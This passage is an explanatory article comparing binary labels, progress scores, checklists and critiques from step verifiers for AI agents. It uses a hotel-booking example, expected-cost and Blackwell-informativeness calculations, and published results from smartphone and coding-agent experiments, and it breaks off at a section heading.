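# Do progress scores and checklists guide AI agents better than binary step labels?

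## What does a step verifier tell an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking in a web browser, running terminal commands, or editing source code. A step verifier is a second model that judges those actions one at a time while the task is running. Its verdict can be a binary label (good or bad), a progress score, a scored checklist, or a written explanation of what is wrong. Developers have built verifiers of all these kinds, often assuming that more detailed verdicts lead the agent to better actions.

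*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents operating a graphical interface have surpassed human performance on many standard benchmarks, and names speed and cost as a key barrier to wider use. A step verifier usually makes an agent slower and more expensive to run, because it requires extra computation at every step it judges. It is worth running only if it prevents enough mistakes to justify the extra time and expense.

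### A hotel booking, step by step

Suppose an agent is told to book a double room in Lisbon for the nights of 12, 13 and 14 March, for no more than €150 a night, with free cancellation. Google's documentation for its Computer Use tool describes the loop such an agent runs. An application sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. The model returns one proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates, sometimes with a safety classification (allowed, needs the user's confirmation, or blocked). If the action isn't blocked and the user gives any confirmation needed, the application executes it and sends back a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the task ends.

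A step is one action plus what the environment returns, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, writes a trajectory as (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), where q is the task, each a is an action and each o is the observation that follows. On the hotel site, a₁ might be typing "Lisbon" into the search box and o₁ the list of suggestions that drops down. Some steps later, aₙ is the click on "Confirm booking" and oₙ is the confirmation page. An outcome verifier would judge the finished attempt once that page appears. A step verifier evaluates a single action, given the history so far. Many papers call it a process reward model or a critic.

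When a chatbot recommends the wrong hotel, the reader can notice the mistake and ignore it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents' actions change things outside the conversation, and their later steps build on what earlier steps assumed. If an agent picks April instead of March at step two, it will compare prices, choose a room and fill in the guest form for the wrong month, and each of those steps will look sensible given the one before.

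The harm a mistake does depends on how far it can be reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes on that basis, and a hotel site has examples of all four. Reading the search results changes nothing, so there is nothing to reverse. A wrong date in the search form is exactly reversible, because the agent can set it back. A confirmed booking with a cancellation fee can't be exactly reversed, so the agent can only compensate by cancelling and paying the fee. A non-refundable booking is irreversible, because the charge stays whatever the agent does next.

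*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of browser agents from Microsoft, calls irreversible actions such as the last step of a payment "critical points". If the user asks for a standard room from 20 to 25 December, as in one sample instruction, the agent should fill in the details provided, ask for whatever is missing, and submit the form only after the user agrees. Software can recognise some critical points without a model. *WebOperator* (2025), a search method for web agents, checks the type of request the browser sends, because certain types usually modify data on the server. Once it confirms such a change, it no longer returns to any earlier page and continues the search from the current one.

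A verifier can judge an action before or after the agent takes it. *VisCritic* (2026) supports both modes and recommends judging afterwards by default, because the real next screen is better evidence than a prediction of it. This works if the agent sets a price filter badly, since the verifier can flag the wrong results and the agent can go back. If the agent makes a non-refundable booking, however, the verdict would arrive after the charge. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) both give irreversible actions as a reason to judge each action before execution. The verifier then has to anticipate the result from the current screen.

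### One click, four verdicts

Suppose the agent has found a suitable hotel, and the page offers the same double room for €118 a night with no refund or €139 with free cancellation. The agent proposes to click on the cheaper rate. A verifier might return any of the following (the values are invented).

| Form | Evaluation of the click on the €118 rate |
|---|---|
| Binary label | Bad |
| Progress score | 0.25 |
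| Checklist | Lisbon: yes. Right nights: yes. Double room: yes. At most €150: yes. Free cancellation: no. Confirmation matches the request: not yet known. |
| Critique | This rate is non-refundable and the user asked for free cancellation. The €139 rate on the same page meets every condition. |

The simplest output is a binary label. Wu and colleagues note that a verifier's judgment could be any value from 0 to 1, but they use Yes or No because they want to establish whether a single action is valid. Their verifier also writes a reason, so even a "binary" verifier may produce more information than the label.

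A progress score is meaningless until it is defined. For the click on the wrong rate, 0.25 is reasonable if the score is the chance that the attempt will succeed. The score might be 0.7 if it is the share of the work already done, because only the guest form and the confirmation remain. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a deliberately loose definition, in which a verifier returns a score after each step, typically between 0 and 1, as a rough evaluation of the trajectory so far.

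A checklist breaks the task into conditions, as *Web-Shepherd* (2025) does for web agents. Some conditions can't be judged until late in the task. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) handles this by letting each rule come out true, false or unknown. One of its example rules is that a hotel confirmation must match the dates the user requested. Turning a checklist into one number then requires deciding how to count the unknowns. The click above meets four of six conditions, and one of the other two is still unknown. It scores 0.8 if the unknown condition is left out and 0.67 if it is counted as unmet. Both scores are high, even though the click breaks an explicit instruction.

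The critique is the only entry in the table that contains a better action. Lee and colleagues' verifier comes close to providing one. When it rates an action "Bad", it assigns the mistake to a predefined error type, such as clicking beside the button or typing before selecting the field, and adds an explanation.

### The label, the number and the message

The table shows what a verifier outputs. That output reflects three separate design choices that papers often conflate: the label developers trained the verifier on, the number software reads from it, and the message, if any, sent back to the agent.

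*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier for smartphone agents on binary labels but uses it to produce continuous scores. Human annotators marked 52,000 interactions as positive or negative, and the verifier learned to produce one of two tokens to match. At run time, the system samples several candidate actions and executes the one with the highest logit for "positive" (a logit is the raw value a model gives to a possible next word before it selects one). The agent receives no message from the verifier.

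The logits also convert into a probability. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual formula. If a is the logit for "yes" and b the logit for "no", the score is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = 2.0 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.82. For another candidate action with a = 1.0 and b = 0.5, it is 0.62. These probabilities rank the first action above the second, but a threshold of 0.5 would label both simply as good. An experiment that compares a "binary" verifier with a "progress" verifier may therefore be comparing two continuous scores that differ only in the labels used to train the verifiers.

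But that probability measures the verifier's confidence that a step is good, not how much the step achieves. Scrolling down the list of rooms is almost certainly harmless and might score 0.95. Clicking the right rate does far more for the booking but might score 0.8 because the verifier is less confident in it.

Repeated sampling is another way to get a number from yes/no verdicts. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) uses it with agents that do household chores in simulated homes. A verifier writes out its reasoning about a proposed action and ends with yes or no. It does this several times for the same action, and the score is the fraction of verdicts that are yes, so seven yeses in ten would give 0.7.

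A verifier can also be trained on binary labels made from numerical scores and still output a number. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier to check the steps of written solutions to problems with images. It starts with estimated step scores between 0 and 1, converts scores of 0.125 or less to the label 0 and scores of 0.75 or more to the label 1, and leaves the steps in between out of the training objective. The trained verifier scores a new step by the probability it gives to the token "1", and a threshold can convert that score to a binary label.

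The word "progress" or "score" in a paper's title is weak evidence of what its verifier returns, because some papers use these words for binary labels. GUI-Shepherd's abstract calls its positive and negative labels "scores". *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a "progress critic" that outputs 0 or 1 with some reasoning. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a "binary score" for each step, which other software then aggregates.

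The message is the easiest of these to overlook, because a verifier can write a great deal that never reaches the agent. Singhi and colleagues' verifier writes long reasoning, but only the averaged verdict has any effect. Zou and colleagues' verifier predicts what a command will do to the code, assesses its contribution to the task and, in some variants, writes a rubric first. All of that text goes into producing a score, which determines which command runs. The coding agent continues from the result without being told why that command was chosen.

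### What software does with the verdict

Developers use step evaluations at run time in roughly three ways, and many systems combine them.

A gate decides whether to execute the proposed action or look for another. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes such a gate for the built-in agent in Google's Chrome browser. A separate model approves or rejects each action according to whether it serves the user's goal. The model receives only a description of the action and none of the untrusted page content, so hostile text on a website cannot manipulate it directly. On the hotel site, such a gate would let the agent set dates and open rooms but block clicks unrelated to the booking. The agent should ask the user before it completes a purchase.

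In best-of-N selection, the agent proposes N actions from the same point, the verifier scores each, and the software executes the one with the highest score. In the hotel example, the candidates could be a click on the €118 rate, one on the €139 rate and one on the back button. Zou and colleagues add a gate to save money. Their verifier first scores the agent's original action, and the software executes it immediately if the score is high enough. If the score is too low, the agent samples alternatives and the same verifier ranks them. With their trained verifiers, fewer than 4 in 100 steps led to a comparison.

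A step verifier can send its evaluation back to the agent as feedback, and the agent then proposes a new action. In Lee and colleagues' system, an action rated "Good" runs immediately, while a "Bad" one returns to the agent with the error type and an explanation before anything on the screen has changed. Chrome's gate also sends feedback to the planning model after a rejection, and the planner can hand control back to the user after repeated rejections. Bhat and colleagues' system returns text whenever a rule is false and allows five corrections by default, after which it gives no solution. Most of its checks run in parallel with the agent's reasoning, but actions that write data wait for the verdict so that the system can block them.

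### The case for more detail

A richer evaluation seems likely to help an agent more than a binary label. The label "bad" doesn't specify whether the problem with the €118 click is the date, the price or the refund policy, and an agent that guesses wrong may change the one thing that was right. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which is about evaluating whole trajectories, argues on similar grounds that a verifier should return a score for the quality of execution, a separate verdict on the outcome, and a report that locates each failure, rather than just success or failure. In *VRPRM*, Chen and colleagues make a related argument about training, which is that a verdict on the final answer supplies one bit, while labels on the steps show where the first error occurred.

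Lee and colleagues extend the argument to run time and direct it against numerical scores as well as binary labels. If every candidate action is poor, a score can only identify the least bad one, whereas an explanation can lead the agent to an action that was not among the candidates. This is a good reason to expect critiques to help, but a weaker reason to expect a finer score to help, since the agent may make the same choice it would have made with a coarser one. Detail also gives the verifier more to get wrong. If it misreads the refund policy, for example, its critique could talk the agent out of the correct rate.

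An experiment can test whether a progress score, a checklist or a critique guides an agent better than a binary label by giving the same agent the same task and the same number of tries with each. If the agent books the right room more often with one of the alternatives, the remaining question is whether the form of the evaluation is responsible, or simply a better verifier.

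## When can a richer evaluation change the agent's choice?

A gate can only execute an action or look for another, and best-of-N selection can only execute one of the N candidates. Extra detail in a verdict therefore helps only when it leads to a different choice that is better on average. How often that happens depends on the decision, the verifier's accuracy, and whether the agent knows how far to trust the detail.

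### One bit is enough for a gate with fixed costs

Suppose a bad step costs 10 units, for example in time spent undoing it. Sampling another action costs 2 and, to keep things simple, always produces a good step. If the proposed action is good with probability p, executing it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The gate should resample when

10(1 − p) > 2, which means p < 0.8.

Suppose a verifier scores one action 0.55 and another 0.75, and both scores are accurate probabilities. Executing them would lead to average losses of 4.5 and 2.5. Both losses exceed 2, so the gate resamples each action. A binary label meaning "at least 0.8" would lead to the same decision as the score, whatever the score is.

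More generally, if a bad step costs c and resampling costs r, the threshold is 1 − r/c. The label has to use the threshold that fits the costs, and these vary from step to step. On the hotel site, a wrong date in the search form is cheap to correct, while a non-refundable booking is very expensive. With resampling still at 2, the same two scores lead to these decisions:

| Cost of a bad step | Threshold | Action scored 0.55 | Action scored 0.75 |
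|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | execute | execute |
| 6 | 0.67 | resample | execute |
| 10 | 0.80 | resample | resample |
| 100 | 0.98 | resample | resample |

In a gate, a score's only advantage over a binary label is that developers can change the threshold later without changing the verifier. A binary label with a threshold fixed at 0.8 is the same for both actions, so it can't support the decisions in the second row.

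The right threshold also depends on the agent. Suppose a resampled action is good only with probability q, and the gate executes it without another check. The expected loss from resampling is then 2 + 10(1 − q), and the threshold falls to q − 0.2. For an agent with q = 0.7, the gate should execute anything above 0.5, and the threshold should be higher for a better agent.

A new agent can also change what a given score means. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared how 19 scoring models rated wrong answers that a larger and a smaller version of the language model Llama 3.1 gave to math problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger version's wrong answers more often. The pattern disappeared when the threshold was reset so that 90% of each Llama version's correct answers passed. A test that returns only pass or fail can't be adjusted this way.

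This assumes that the score is an accurate probability. If actions with a score of 0.85 are good only 60% of the time, a gate with a threshold of 0.8 will execute them at an expected cost of 4, when resampling would have cost 2. The usual remedy is calibration, which means checking how often past actions with a given score were good and correcting the scores to match.

### Deciding when to stop

When the decision is whether to abandon the whole attempt, the history of scores matters as well as the latest one. *E-valuator* uses the scores from any verifier to decide after each step whether to continue or stop. It is designed to limit the false alarm rate, the share of successful attempts that it would wrongly stop.

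A rule such as "stop if the score falls below 0.1" doesn't limit false alarms to 10%, partly because a long attempt gives the score many chances to dip. If a successful attempt had an independent 5% chance of a low score at each step, 64% of successful attempts would have at least one low score within 20 steps.

Calibrating the scores doesn't limit false alarms either. A calibrated score is the probability that an attempt with that score succeeds, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that score low enough to be stopped. *E-valuator* gives the example of a verifier that scores 99% of attempts at 0.005 and the other 1% at 0.5, with both scores perfectly calibrated. Successes in the low-scoring group make up 0.495% of all attempts (0.99 × 0.005), and those in the high-scoring group make up 0.5% (0.01 × 0.5). Stopping every attempt that scores below 0.01 therefore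 stops about half of all successes, although the intended limit was 1%.

The method needs a set of past attempts with their scores and final outcomes, which it divides into two parts. It uses one part to estimate, for each step t, the ratio

Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far in failing attempts) / (probability of the scores so far in successful attempts).

A simple classifier that predicts success from the scores so far is enough to estimate this. A ratio of 8 means that the scores are eight times as likely in a failing attempt as in a successful one. Suppose, for illustration, that scores are independent across steps and that a mediocre score is twice as common in failing attempts. Three mediocre scores in a row then give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, even though none of them is alarming alone. A binary label that counted all three as "good" would lose this evidence. (The method itself doesn't assume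 independence.)

The other part of the data sets the threshold. For each successful attempt, the method records the highest value of M at any step. For a limit of 10%, it picks a threshold that roughly 90% of these maxima stay below, with a margin for the sample size. Using the maximum accounts for the repeated checks. If new attempts resemble the calibration data, the false alarm rate is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data. The experiments split a target of 10% into α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01. This requires at least 49 successful attempts, because (1 − α)ⁿ must not exceed δ, where n is the number of successful attempts. With fewer, the method never stops an attempt.

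The history of scores helped considerably on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. With a false alarm limit of 40%, a threshold on the raw score caught 84% of failing attempts but also stopped 60% of successful ones, while *E-valuator* caught 78% and stopped 31%. Applying *E-valuator*'s threshold procedure to the latest score alone, without the ratio, reduced false alarms to 12% but caught only 36% of failures.

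Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, are less convinced that it is needed. They calibrated a single threshold on the raw score and compared it with two versions of E-valuator on step-by-step mathematics. With a comparable guarantee, the simple threshold caught about as many wrong solutions and raised the alarm earlier, on average about halfway through. But their measure of delay counts only the failures a method catches, so a method that catches extra failures late looks slower. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. When they replaced the step verifier's score with the generating model's own confidence in its words, the share of failures caught at a 30% limit fell from above 90% to around 50%.

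The statistics become harder when the agent sees the scores and revises its actions, because it may find actions that the verifier wrongly accepts. In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) give a procedure that limits the expected share of accepted proposals that are wrong, even if each proposal depends in some arbitrary way on earlier scores. The procedure still needs labelled past runs of the same loop, and they tested it on simulations and protein design rather than on computer-use agents.

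### Choosing among five candidates

Best-of-N selection uses more of the detail in an evaluation than a gate does, because it compares candidates with each other. Suppose an agent samples five candidate actions, each with an independent 0.4 probability of being good. A binary verifier passes 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones.

Out of 100 candidates, 40 are good and 32 of those pass. Of the 60 bad ones, 12 pass. So 44 candidates pass, and 32/44 = 72.7% of them are good. Of the 56 that fail, 8 are good, or 14.3%. The chance that all five candidates fail is 0.56⁵ = 0.055. If the software picks at random among those that pass, or among all five if none does, the chance of executing a good action is

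0.945 × 0.727 + 0.055 × 0.143 = 0.687 + 0.008 = 0.695.

The verifier therefore raises the rate from 40% to about 69.5%. Iyengar gives the general formula for the first term, (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s is the probability that a candidate passes (here 0.44) and a is the probability that it is good and passes (0.32).

Now split "passed" into a high and a middle level, without changing which candidates pass. In one version of the split, good candidates are high 50% of the time and middle 30%, while bad ones are high 5% and middle 15%. In the other version, good candidates are high 30% and middle 50%, while bad ones are high 15% and middle 5%. Per 100 candidates, this gives:

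| Level | Informative split: good / bad | Share good | Misleading split: good / bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 / 3 | 87.0% | 12 / 9 | 57.1% |
| Middle | 12 / 9 | 57.1% | 20 / 3 | 87.0% |
| Failed | 8 / 48 | 14.3% | 8 / 48 | 14.3% |

The software now picks at random from the highest level that any candidate reaches. With the informative split, 23% of candidates are high, so the chance that at least one of the five is high is 1 − 0.77⁵ = 0.729. The chance that none is high but at least one is middle is 0.77⁵ − 0.56⁵ = 0.216. The result is

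0.729 × 0.870 + 0.216 × 0.571 + 0.055 × 0.143 = 0.634 + 0.123 + 0.008 = 0.765.

The extra detail raises the rate by about seven percentage points, and a stricter binary label can't match that gain. If only the high candidates passed, the rate would be 0.729 × 0.870 + 0.271 × 0.260 = 0.704. In a gate, the consequences of each decision set the threshold in advance, but no single cut-off works for every selection, because a middle candidate is the right choice only if no other candidate is better.

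With the misleading split, 21% of candidates are high. At least one of the five is high with probability 1 − 0.79⁵ = 0.692, and the best level is middle with probability 0.79⁵ − 0.56⁵ = 0.253. If the agent trusts the levels, the result is

0.692 × 0.571 + 0.253 × 0.870 + 0.055 × 0.143 = 0.395 + 0.220 + 0.008 = 0.623.

The rate drops to about 62.3%, lower than with the plain binary label, even though the same candidates pass. On the hotel site, a verifier that gives too much weight to price could produce this pattern by rating the €118 non-refundable room as high and the €139 room with free cancellation as middle.

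Finally, take a more accurate binary verifier, which passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. Per 100 candidates, 36 good and 6 bad ones pass, so 85.7% of those that pass are good. Of the 58 that fail, 4 are good, or 6.9%. All five fail with probability 0.58⁵ = 0.066, and the result is

0.934 × 0.857 + 0.066 × 0.069 = 0.800 + 0.005 = 0.805.

Halving the error rates raises the result by 11 points, to about 80.5%, while the informative levels raise it by 7. If an experiment replaces a binary verifier with a more accurate one that also returns scores, an improvement due to the accuracy could easily be mistaken for an effect of the scores. *T1* (2025), a study of small language models that use tools to check their answers, proves a related result for a simple case in which the generator is right half the time. For any N of at least 2, best-of-N selection is more successful when a binary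 verifier recognises more of the wrong outputs.

With 12 or more candidates, however, the informative three-level verifier does slightly better than the more accurate binary one. At least one candidate is then very likely to be rated high, so the result depends mostly on how reliable that rating is. Of the candidates rated high, 87.0% are good, compared with 85.7% of those that pass the binary check.

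Choosing the complete solution with the highest score helped in some tests and hurt in others. Iyengar analysed a coding agent's verifier-scored attempts to fix real software bugs. With two or more attempts per bug, submitting the one with the highest score beat every pass/fail threshold tested on the same scores. On mathematics problems, the highest combined score from a set of verifiers picked a correct answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by yes/no judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest score was right only about 43% of the time, while a single yes/no call to a judge gave 46–49%. The scores and the judges came from different verifiers, so the mathematics and GPQA comparisons don't isolate the effect of detail, but the GPQA result shows that selecting by the top score can be less accurate than using a yes/no judge.

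The worked example also overstates how much sampling helps, because it treats every step as equally hard. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer for 96% of them, but they did so for only 61%, because the model almost never solved some problems. In the worked example, at least one of the five proposed actions is good with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92.2%. No label, score or checklist used only to choose among them can raise the chance of a good action above that, but a critique might if it leads the agent to propose a new action.

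### Why more information can hurt

The misleading levels seem to conflict with a classic result in statistics, that more information can't make a decision-maker worse off. The mathematician David Blackwell developed the theory behind it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, treats an experiment as anything that returns signals with probabilities that depend on the true state of the world. A verifier fits this definition, with "good action" and "bad action" as the two states. The informative three-level verifier is the experiment P, and the binary verifier is Q:

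| True state | P: high | P: middle | P: failed | Q: passed | Q: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In Blackwell's theory, P is more informative than Q if, in every decision problem, someone who sees P can achieve anything that someone who sees Q can. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves that this holds exactly when PM = Q for some matrix M that "garbles" the signal. Such a matrix replaces each signal of P with a signal of Q, possibly at random, without using any further information about the true state. Here M replaces both "high" and "middle" with "passed", so P is more informative than Q.

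An ideal decision-maker can't lose from having P, because they can always merge its levels and act as they would have with Q. If they know how reliable each level is, they can often do better. With the misleading split, they would notice that middle candidates are good 87.0% of the time and high ones only 57.1%, and would choose middle candidates first. Their success rate would be 76.5%, the same as with the informative split, because the two verifiers differ only in the names of their levels. If they trusted the names and chose high candidates first, their success rate would be 62.3%, about 14 points lower.

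The same reasoning applies to checklists. Reducing a checklist to the share of conditions met garbles it, because two actions that break different conditions can get the same number. An ideal decision-maker would therefore rather see the checklist itself.

Many pairs of verifiers can't be ranked this way. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that with two states the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, which here are passing a bad action and failing a good one. If developers can tolerate passing only 5% of bad actions, the three-level verifier can pass 50% of good ones by accepting only "high". The 90%/10% binary verifier can pass only 45% of good ones, because it would have to discard half of its passes at random to meet that limit. If the limit is 10%, the binary verifier passes 90% of good actions and the three-level verifier at most 60%. Neither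 is better for every purpose, which is why the better verifier above depended on the number of candidates.

An agent that takes scores at face value doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem. Best-of-N software that always executes the highest-scoring action relies on higher scores meaning better actions, and a gate that compares scores with 0.8 relies on a score of 0.85 meaning an 85% chance that the action is good. An ideal decision-maker would know how often each score is right and combine that with how often the agent's actions are good in the first place.

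Even a decision-maker who gets the order right can lose from extra detail. Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) gives an example with a choice between doing nothing, which pays 0, and acting, which gains 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of the favourable state is above 0.6, and that probability starts at 0.5. A coarse signal moves it to 0 in a third of cases and to 3/4 in the rest. A finer signal splits the 3/4 into two equally likely values, 5/8 and 7/8. Someone who updates correctly acts at all three of these higher probabilities and earns 5 on average with either signal.

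An overly cautious decision-maker might move only halfway from 0.5 to the correct probability. With the coarse signal, they arrive at 5/8, act, and still earn 5. With the finer signal, when the correct probability is 5/8, they arrive at 9/16. This is below the 0.6 needed to act, so they miss a small gain in a third of cases. Their average falls to about 4.58, even though the finer signal is accurate.

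Overreacting to a signal can do more damage than underreacting. If a signal should raise the probability only to 9/16, doing nothing is still right, but someone who raises it to 5/8 will act and lose money on average. They would have been better off without the signal. Whitmeyer notes that this loss can be arbitrarily large in some decisions, and credits Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023) with showing that someone who underreacts in this way never does worse than with no information. An agent that treats a weakly informative score of 0.9 as near-certainty is overreacting in this sense.

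Developers with enough labelled steps can correct for this outside the agent by measuring how often each level is right, then reordering the levels or merging those that add nothing. In the example, merging would bring the misleading verifier back to 69.5%. But this works only if the detailed verdict contains the binary one, as it does here by construction. A model may make different mistakes when it produces a progress score or checklist than when it answers "good or bad", and Blackwell's theorem then doesn't guarantee that the more detailed verdict is more useful.

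## What happens when only the form of the evaluation changes?

Published experiments rarely change only the form of the evaluation. The ones that come closest find small differences between forms. Differences tend to be larger when the verifier itself changes, when it runs at different times, or when it has more information about the task.

### One verifier, used as a judge and as a ranker

*Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested GAIA, a verifier trained on binary labels, in two ways on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in live smartphone apps. In the accept/reject version, the agent tried again when GAIA rejected an attempt. The ranking version picked the best of N candidates by GAIA's logit for the word "Correct". The experiment also included GUI-Critic-R1, another binary verifier, and BBCritic, the paper's own ranker.

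| Verifier | Use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.5% |
| GAIA | Accept/reject | 27.2% |
| GAIA | Ranking | 26.8% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | Accept/reject | 29.4% |
| BBCritic, smaller version | Ranking | 29.8% |
| BBCritic, larger version | Ranking | 30.2% |

Switching GAIA from accept/reject to ranking lowered performance by 0.4 points, about half a task on a benchmark of just over a hundred tasks. Keeping accept/reject but replacing GAIA with GUI-Critic-R1 raised performance by 2.2 points. The figures have no spreads, and the two ways of using GAIA may also have sampled different numbers of actions. The results show no benefit from the continuous score, but they can't rule out a small one.

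The way the software used the score may have been part of the problem. Sun and colleagues show GAIA's output for eleven possible actions on a YouTube channel page, where the task is to subscribe. GAIA labeled the two clicks on the Subscribe button "Correct" and everything else "Wrong". But the main Subscribe click scored −4.66, the eighth highest of the eleven. The highest score, −3.81, went to opening an app without naming one. Software that ranked these actions by score would therefore have opened the app, even though following the binary verdict would have led it to subscribe.

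The probable cause is that the score uses the logit for "Correct" without comparing it with the logit for "Wrong". The score can be low for a good action even if the logit for "Wrong" is lower. A score can therefore carry less usable information than the label from the same model.

### Binary labels can teach a verifier to rank

BBCritic returns a continuous score, but it too learned from binary labels. In its training data, one action on each screen is correct and all the others are wrong. It differs from an ordinary binary verifier in its loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

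The usual choice, binary cross-entropy, treats every action separately. For a wrong action with score s, the pressure to lower the score is

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The contrastive loss in BBCritic compares the actions on a screen with each other. Leaving out a constant that controls sharpness, the pressure on a wrong action is its share of the total

eˢ / (sum of eˢ over the correct action and all wrong ones).

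Suppose the correct action scores 2, a tempting wrong one 1.5 and an irrelevant one −2. The gradient pushing down the tempting action's score is 0.82 under cross-entropy and 0.37 under the contrastive loss. If the correct action's score rises to 5, it clearly outranks the others, and the contrastive gradient falls to 0.03. The cross-entropy gradient stays at 0.82 because it doesn't depend on the correct action's score. Sun and colleagues argue that cross-entropy therefore makes a verifier overfit to doubtful labels, since it pushes down a reasonable detour as hard as a real mistake.

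They tested the two losses with the same model and data, varying the number of wrong actions per screen from 2 to 16. On AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded smartphone tasks, the verifier trained with the contrastive loss picked the right action on 65.6% of steps with 2 wrong actions and 66.4% with 16. With cross-entropy, the figures were 54.4% and 50.8%. In the paper's main comparison on AndroidControl, the agent reached 57.9% without a verifier, so the cross-entropy verifier may have made the agent less accurate.

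A gap of 11 to 16 points is far larger than the gap between accepting and ranking with GAIA. Neither the label type nor the score type explains it, because both verifiers were trained on binary labels and returned continuous scores. The contrastive loss trained the verifier for the comparison it was later used to make.

The change in form didn't reliably teach finer distinctions. Sun and colleagues also built a test with four levels of action quality, from optimal to unrelated. One comparison pairs actions that advance the task by a detour with plausible actions that don't advance it. BBCritic ranked the detour higher 51% to 53% of the time and GAIA 46% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

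### A coding verifier with and without a checklist

SWE-VERIFIER is the most extensive comparison of scores and checklists at run time. Zou and colleagues trained several versions of the small model Qwen3.5-4B and tested each with two coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects.

The training data came from 500 successful attempts by two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step of these attempts, Zou and colleagues sampled five alternative actions from weaker and stronger models, discarded near-duplicates and ran the rest. Given the results, the teacher model, GPT-5.6, wrote a predicted outcome for each action, an assessment of progress, a checklist for the whole group and a score from 0 to 1 for each action. This produced 30,000 labelled actions from 6,000 steps.

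Three trained versions of the verifier differ in what they write:

- *Score Only* gives a score without writing a checklist.
- *Joint Rubric* writes the checklist and the score in one call.
- *Two-Stage Rubric* writes a checklist in one call and scores the action against it in another.

The table shows the average share of issues solved and its reported spread, the equivalent number of issues, and the share of steps at which the verifier compared several candidates.

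| Verifier | MiniMax-M2.7 | Issues | Steps compared | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Issues | Steps compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 377 | 0% | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 363 | 0% |
| Untrained | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 385 | 12.61% | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 368 | 8.01% |
| Score Only | 76.93% ± 0.95 | 385 | 0.45% | 73.20% ± 0.35 | 366 | 3.94% |
| Joint Rubric | 76.87% ± 0.81 | 384 | 3.40% | 73.93% ± 1.03 | 370 | 3.54% |
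| Two-Stage Rubric | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 386 | 3.43% | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 371 | 3.59% |

With MiniMax-M2.7, writing the checklist first solved about one more issue in 500 than giving a score alone. The results for each version have a spread of four to five issues, so this gap is not evidence of a difference. Writing the checklist and the score together made no difference either.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two-stage version solved about five more issues than Score Only, a gap of 1.07 points. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, which the figures fit, the standard error of that gap is

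√((1.01² + 0.35²) / 3) ≈ 0.62.

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −1 to +3 points. The checklist may have helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

The DeepSeek comparison is still the better test, because all versions used the same threshold of 0.2 and the three trained ones compared candidates about equally often. For MiniMax, Zou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each version, using 202 of the 500 issues on which they then reported results. As a result, Score Only compared candidates about once in every five issues, while the two-stage version did so about 1.6 times per issue.

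The study doesn't include a purely binary version, but its gate is nearly binary because it executes any action that scores at least 0.2. On the teacher's scale, 0.5 means redundant but harmless, 0.7 to 0.9 means strong, and 1.0 means ideal. The gate treats all of these alike, so a finer score matters only on the few steps where the verifier ranks alternatives.

The two-stage version has another weakness there, because each candidate gets its own checklist and the small verifier never sees the candidates together. A score of 0.8 on an easy checklist could therefore beat 0.7 on a demanding one. The teacher avoided this problem by using one checklist for the whole group.

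A binary version would lose the order among candidates that pass. When *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) used binary verifiers to choose among whole trajectories, several often passed, and the software took the last of them. A binary verdict still helped when the verifier derived it from a checklist written for the task. With an early-stopping rule, the paper's verifier closed about 69% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing a successful trajectory where one existed.

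### When the verifier runs matters more

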